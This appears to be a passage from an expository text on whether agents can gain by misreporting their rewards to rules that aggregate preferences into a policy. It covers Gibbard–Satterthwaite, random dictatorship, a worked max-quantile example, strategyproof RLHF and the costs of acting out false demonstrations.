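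It is less certain that lower perplexity means people would agree more. Blair and Larson compared the model's probabilities with ratings from 42 participants, who each wrote an opinion on abortion and rated five statements. The correlation rose as the model was given more of a participant's opinion, but they describe it as somewhat low even with the full text.

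## Whether agents gain by misreporting their rewards

All these rules take the agents' reward functions as given. If agents report their own rewards, some may do better by lying. A rule is strategyproof if no agent can raise its true return by misreporting its rewards.

The crudest lie, exaggerating every reward by the same factor, doesn't change an agent's volume ranks. To gain under a volume-based rule, an agent has to misstate how it ranks policies.

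### The theorem for finite lists

Suppose each voter submits a ranking of a finite list of candidates, and a rule picks one winner. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if voters may submit any ranking and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships. A dictatorship always picks one fixed voter's favourite among the candidates that can win.

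Under plurality, a voter can gain by misreporting. In the earlier election with 100 voters, x had one more first-place vote than y or z. If one voter who ranks them z, y, x votes for y instead of z, y ties with x. The voter prefers y to x, so the tie is better for that voter than a win for x.

Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for policies. It doesn't follow directly from the theorem, because agents can't rank policies in any order. For instance, an agent who prefers A to B must also prefer a mixture with more A and less B to one with less A and more B. Such restrictions sometimes remove any reason to lie, as they do under majority voting with one state and only two actions.

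### A profitable lie under the max-quantile rule

With honest reports in the three-action example, the max-quantile rule, which maximises the lowest volume rank, chooses the uniform policy.

Suppose agent 1 reports (1, 1, 0) instead of (1, ½, 0), claiming to value B as highly as A. Its reported return is a + b = 1 − c, and its reported F is v². The uniform policy gives it a reported return of ⅔, which has a rank of 4/9, so the rule favors policies that give agent 1 a higher reported return.

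For every policy, three times agent 1's reported return plus twice agent 2's return plus four times agent 3's equals 5. No policy can therefore raise all three, and the best policy is the one that gives the agents equal ranks. Three equations determine it:

1. The probabilities add up to 1: a + b + c = 1.
2. Agents 2 and 3 have the same F, so they need equal returns: b + ½c = ½a + c.
3. Agent 1's reported rank equals agent 2's rank: (1 − c)² = 2(b + ½c)².

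The second equation gives b = ½(a + c) = ½(1 − b), so b = ⅓. The third then becomes 1 − c = √2 · (⅓ + ½c), so c ≈ 0.310 and a ≈ 0.357.

| Agent 1's report | Chosen policy | Agent 1's true return | Return of agents 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, ½, 0), the truth | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.357, 0.333, 0.310) | 0.524 | 0.488 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.310, 0.333, 0.357) | 0.476 | 0.512 |

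When agent 1 exaggerates how much it likes B, the rule moves probability from C, agent 1's worst action, to A, its best, and leaves the probability of B unchanged. The opposite lie, that B is worth nothing, hurts agent 1. It makes most policies look bad for agent 1, so the uniform policy appears to rank higher for agent 1 than it does, and the rule moves probability from A to C.

If all three agents lie by claiming that their second choice is as good as their first, the rule again chooses the uniform policy. But if only agents 2 and 3 lie, agent 1's return falls to 0.481. Agent 1 therefore does better by lying whether the other two are both honest or both lying.

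Here lying only redistributes returns, but it can also reduce their total. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a rule that picks the action with the highest total reported reward. One action has the features (½, ½) and the other has (¾, 0). The first person's reward is the first feature and the second person's is the second, so the rule picks the first action and each person gets ½. If the first person claims to dislike the second feature as much as the second person likes it, their weights on that feature cancel and the rule picks the second action. The first person's reward rises to ¾, the second person's falls to 0, and the total falls from 1 to ¾.

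### One state and random dictatorship

When there is only one state, a policy is a lottery over actions, and agents compare lotteries by expected reward. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) characterised the strategyproof rules that choose lotteries using only each agent's ranking of the alternatives. The max-quantile rule's choice also depends on how B compares with mixtures of A and C. A theorem in Hylland's unpublished 1980 paper covers rules that use such comparisons too.

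Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, state its conditions:

- there are finitely many alternatives, and at least three;
- each agent has exactly one best alternative and may report any utilities that satisfy this condition;
- if all agents have the same best alternative, the rule gives it probability 1.

A rule that meets these conditions is strategyproof exactly when it is a random dictatorship. In a random dictatorship, each agent has a fixed probability of being the dictator, whatever anyone reports, and the rule selects the dictator's favourite policy.

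Agent 1's lie in the worked example falls just outside these conditions, because the agent reports two best actions. If it instead claimed that B is worth 0.99, the lie would meet the conditions and give a true return of 0.5236 instead of 0.5237. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) cites results by Hylland and Nandeibam that leave only a weak form of random dictatorship when agents can have several best alternatives.

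The 2007 proof by Dutta and colleagues has a gap. In an erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) acknowledge that one step swaps the order of two limits without justification. They could close the gap only by adding an assumption, such as that an alternative everyone ranks last gets probability 0. Every Pareto optimal rule meets this condition, because moving probability from such an alternative to some agent's favourite helps that agent and harms nobody. Hylland and Nandeibam each give another proof of the theorem.

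In the three-action example, a random dictatorship with equal probabilities produces the uniform policy. If nine agents want A and a tenth wants B, it chooses A with probability 0.9, as the proportional veto core does, but without computing volumes. However, it ignores compromises. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 agents with different favourites but the same second choice, which a random dictatorship never selects. If each agent values its favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and the other agents' favourites at 0, the random dictatorship gives each agent an expected value of 0.001, while the second choice would give each 0.99.

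The same reasoning shows that a random dictatorship isn't always Pareto optimal if two or more agents could be the dictator. Suppose two such agents each value the other's favourite action at 0, and everyone else's favourite is a third action that the two value at almost 1. Moving all the probability to the third action then makes everyone better off. A strategyproof rule that always chooses a Pareto optimal policy must therefore have a single dictator. Gibbard reached the same conclusion for rules that use only the order of preferences.

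This settles the conjecture for problems with one state and at least three actions, if a reasonable rule must be Pareto optimal. With the tie-breaks described earlier, max-quantile, volume Borda, approval voting and the sequential veto algorithm all choose Pareto optimal policies, and none has a dictator. So under each of these rules, there is some one-state problem in which an agent can gain by lying about its rewards.

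Limiting how finely agents can express their rewards would help only a little. Dutta and colleagues give a strategyproof rule for two agents and three alternatives when unequal utilities must be at least η apart. If the agents have different favourites but share a second choice that both value at ½ or more, the rule can give that second choice a probability of up to η/(1 + η), which is 1/9 when η = ⅛. They also prove that any converging sequence of strategyproof and unanimous rules approaches a random dictatorship as η shrinks to 0.

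### Larger decision processes

With several states, Hylland's theorem no longer applies directly. If each deterministic policy is treated as an alternative, agents cannot report arbitrary utilities, because each policy's return has to come from a reward function over state-action pairs. Dutta and colleagues mention an extension of random dictatorship to convex sets of alternatives, but it assumes strictly convex preferences with a single peak. Returns are linear in occupancies, so agents' preferences are not strictly convex.

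For some processes, a direct counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is false. One example is the earlier process with two actions and 243 states that every policy visits equally often. An odd number of agents could choose the action in each state by a separate majority vote. An agent's return is an average over the states, and its vote in one state affects only that state's contribution, so it can't gain by voting for the action it likes less. This rule is therefore strategyproof. It also has no dictator, respects unanimity and can produce 2²⁴³ different policies.

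However, it isn't always Pareto optimal. Suppose there are three such states, three agents, and the actions "yes" and "no". Each agent gets a reward of 3 for "yes" in its own state and 1 for "no" in each of the others. "No" wins two to one in every state, which gives each agent an average reward of ⅔, but "yes" in every state would give each agent 1. A general version of the conjecture would therefore have to require Pareto optimality or exclude processes like this one. No proof of such a version seems to have appeared by October 2026.

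Kleine Buening and colleagues study a related rule for people who train a system by comparing pairs of trajectories. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The rule estimates each person's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well under the medians, allowing for error in the estimates. In the process with two actions per state, if the estimates are exact, taking medians amounts to the majority vote described above.

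They prove that the rule is approximately strategyproof if the average feature values that policies can achieve fill a box, so that each feature can be set independently of the others. The 243-dimensional cube meets this condition, but the triangle in the three-action example does not. With n comparisons per person, the bound on what anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it.

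The paper also proves that the rule approaches the highest total reward as people and comparisons are added. This result relies on the median weights approaching the mean weights, which may not happen when a minority cares strongly. In the example with "yes" and "no", adding a thousand copies of each agent leaves the median in favour of "no" and the mean in favour of "yes".

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without the box condition, a strategyproof method for k agents achieves at most 1/k of the highest total reward in the worst case. An equal random dictatorship guarantees that fraction if returns run from 0 to 1, because each agent has a 1/k chance of getting its maximum.

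### Acting out a lie

Alamdari and colleagues reply that manipulation would be difficult if an algorithm infers the rewards from behaviour. An agent would then have to act so that the algorithm infers a false reward function, and that function would have to result in a better policy for the agent. They expect this to reduce the problem but did not test it.

Working out which dishonest demonstration to give need not be hard. In the three-action example, agent 1 can choose A and B equally often. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives a polynomial-time method for finding such a demonstration against a common type of algorithm, which fits one reward function to everyone's demonstrations so that the resulting policy matches their average features. If two of three people demonstrate feature values of 0.2 and 0.4 and the third wants an average of 0.5, the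 third should demonstrate 0.9. Finding the achievable demonstration closest to that target is a least-squares problem over occupancy measures. In a small grid world, the paper's solver found the best dishonest demonstration very quickly. But volume-based rules use a separate reward function for each agent, so this result does not test them directly.

An agent can also lose reward by acting out a lie. Agent 1 earns 1 per step by always choosing A and ¾ by choosing A and B equally often, so it loses ¼ per step during the false demonstration. Once the chosen policy is running, the agent gains about 0.024 per step from the lie. It therefore gains overall if the policy runs for more than about 10.6 times as long as the demonstration, which is likely for a system that observes people briefly and then operates for years.

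How much reward an agent loses by lying also depends on how the algorithm interprets behaviour. If the algorithm assumes that every action an agent takes is optimal, even occasional use of B implies that B is as good as A. An agent that chooses B 1% of the time loses only 0.005 per step, and it then gains from the lie if the policy runs for about a fifth as long as the demonstration.

Fickinger and colleagues model this trade-off with a weight β on the reward the demonstrator gets during the demonstration, relative to the reward it gets from the system's later behaviour. For plurality voting with three voters, three alternatives and random tie-breaking, they calculate the share of possible utility functions for which a voter's best vote depends on the others' votes. This share falls from 1/3 when β = 0 to 1/9 when β = 1. In their grid world, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when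 β was above about 100.

They also prove that honesty is always best when β exceeds M/γ, where M is the largest possible reward and γ is the smallest gap between any person's best reward and a lower one. This holds for a single action because a person who lies loses at least βγ and gains at most M. But their bound does not grow with the length of the demonstration. Over T steps, a person who lies could gain up to T · M and lose reward only through one small detour, so long demonstrations may need a much larger β.

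The argument that people lose by misreporting applies only when their observed actions have consequences for them, as when a system learns from how they do their own work. It doesn't apply when people fill in a questionnaire or compare trajectories, because they lose nothing by answering falsely. Observed behaviour can also have no consequences for the person observed. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and in less than a day users had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the writers.

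Even honest behaviour may reveal too little about an agent's rewards. Fickinger and colleagues give an example in which two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle action has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. In the earlier three-action example, an honest agent 1 always chooses A, which is consistent with rewards of (1, 0, 0) as well as its true rewards of (1, ½, 0). If the algorithm inferred (1, 0, 0), the max-quantile rule would give agent 1 a return of 0.476, the same as if it had falsely reported that B was worthless.
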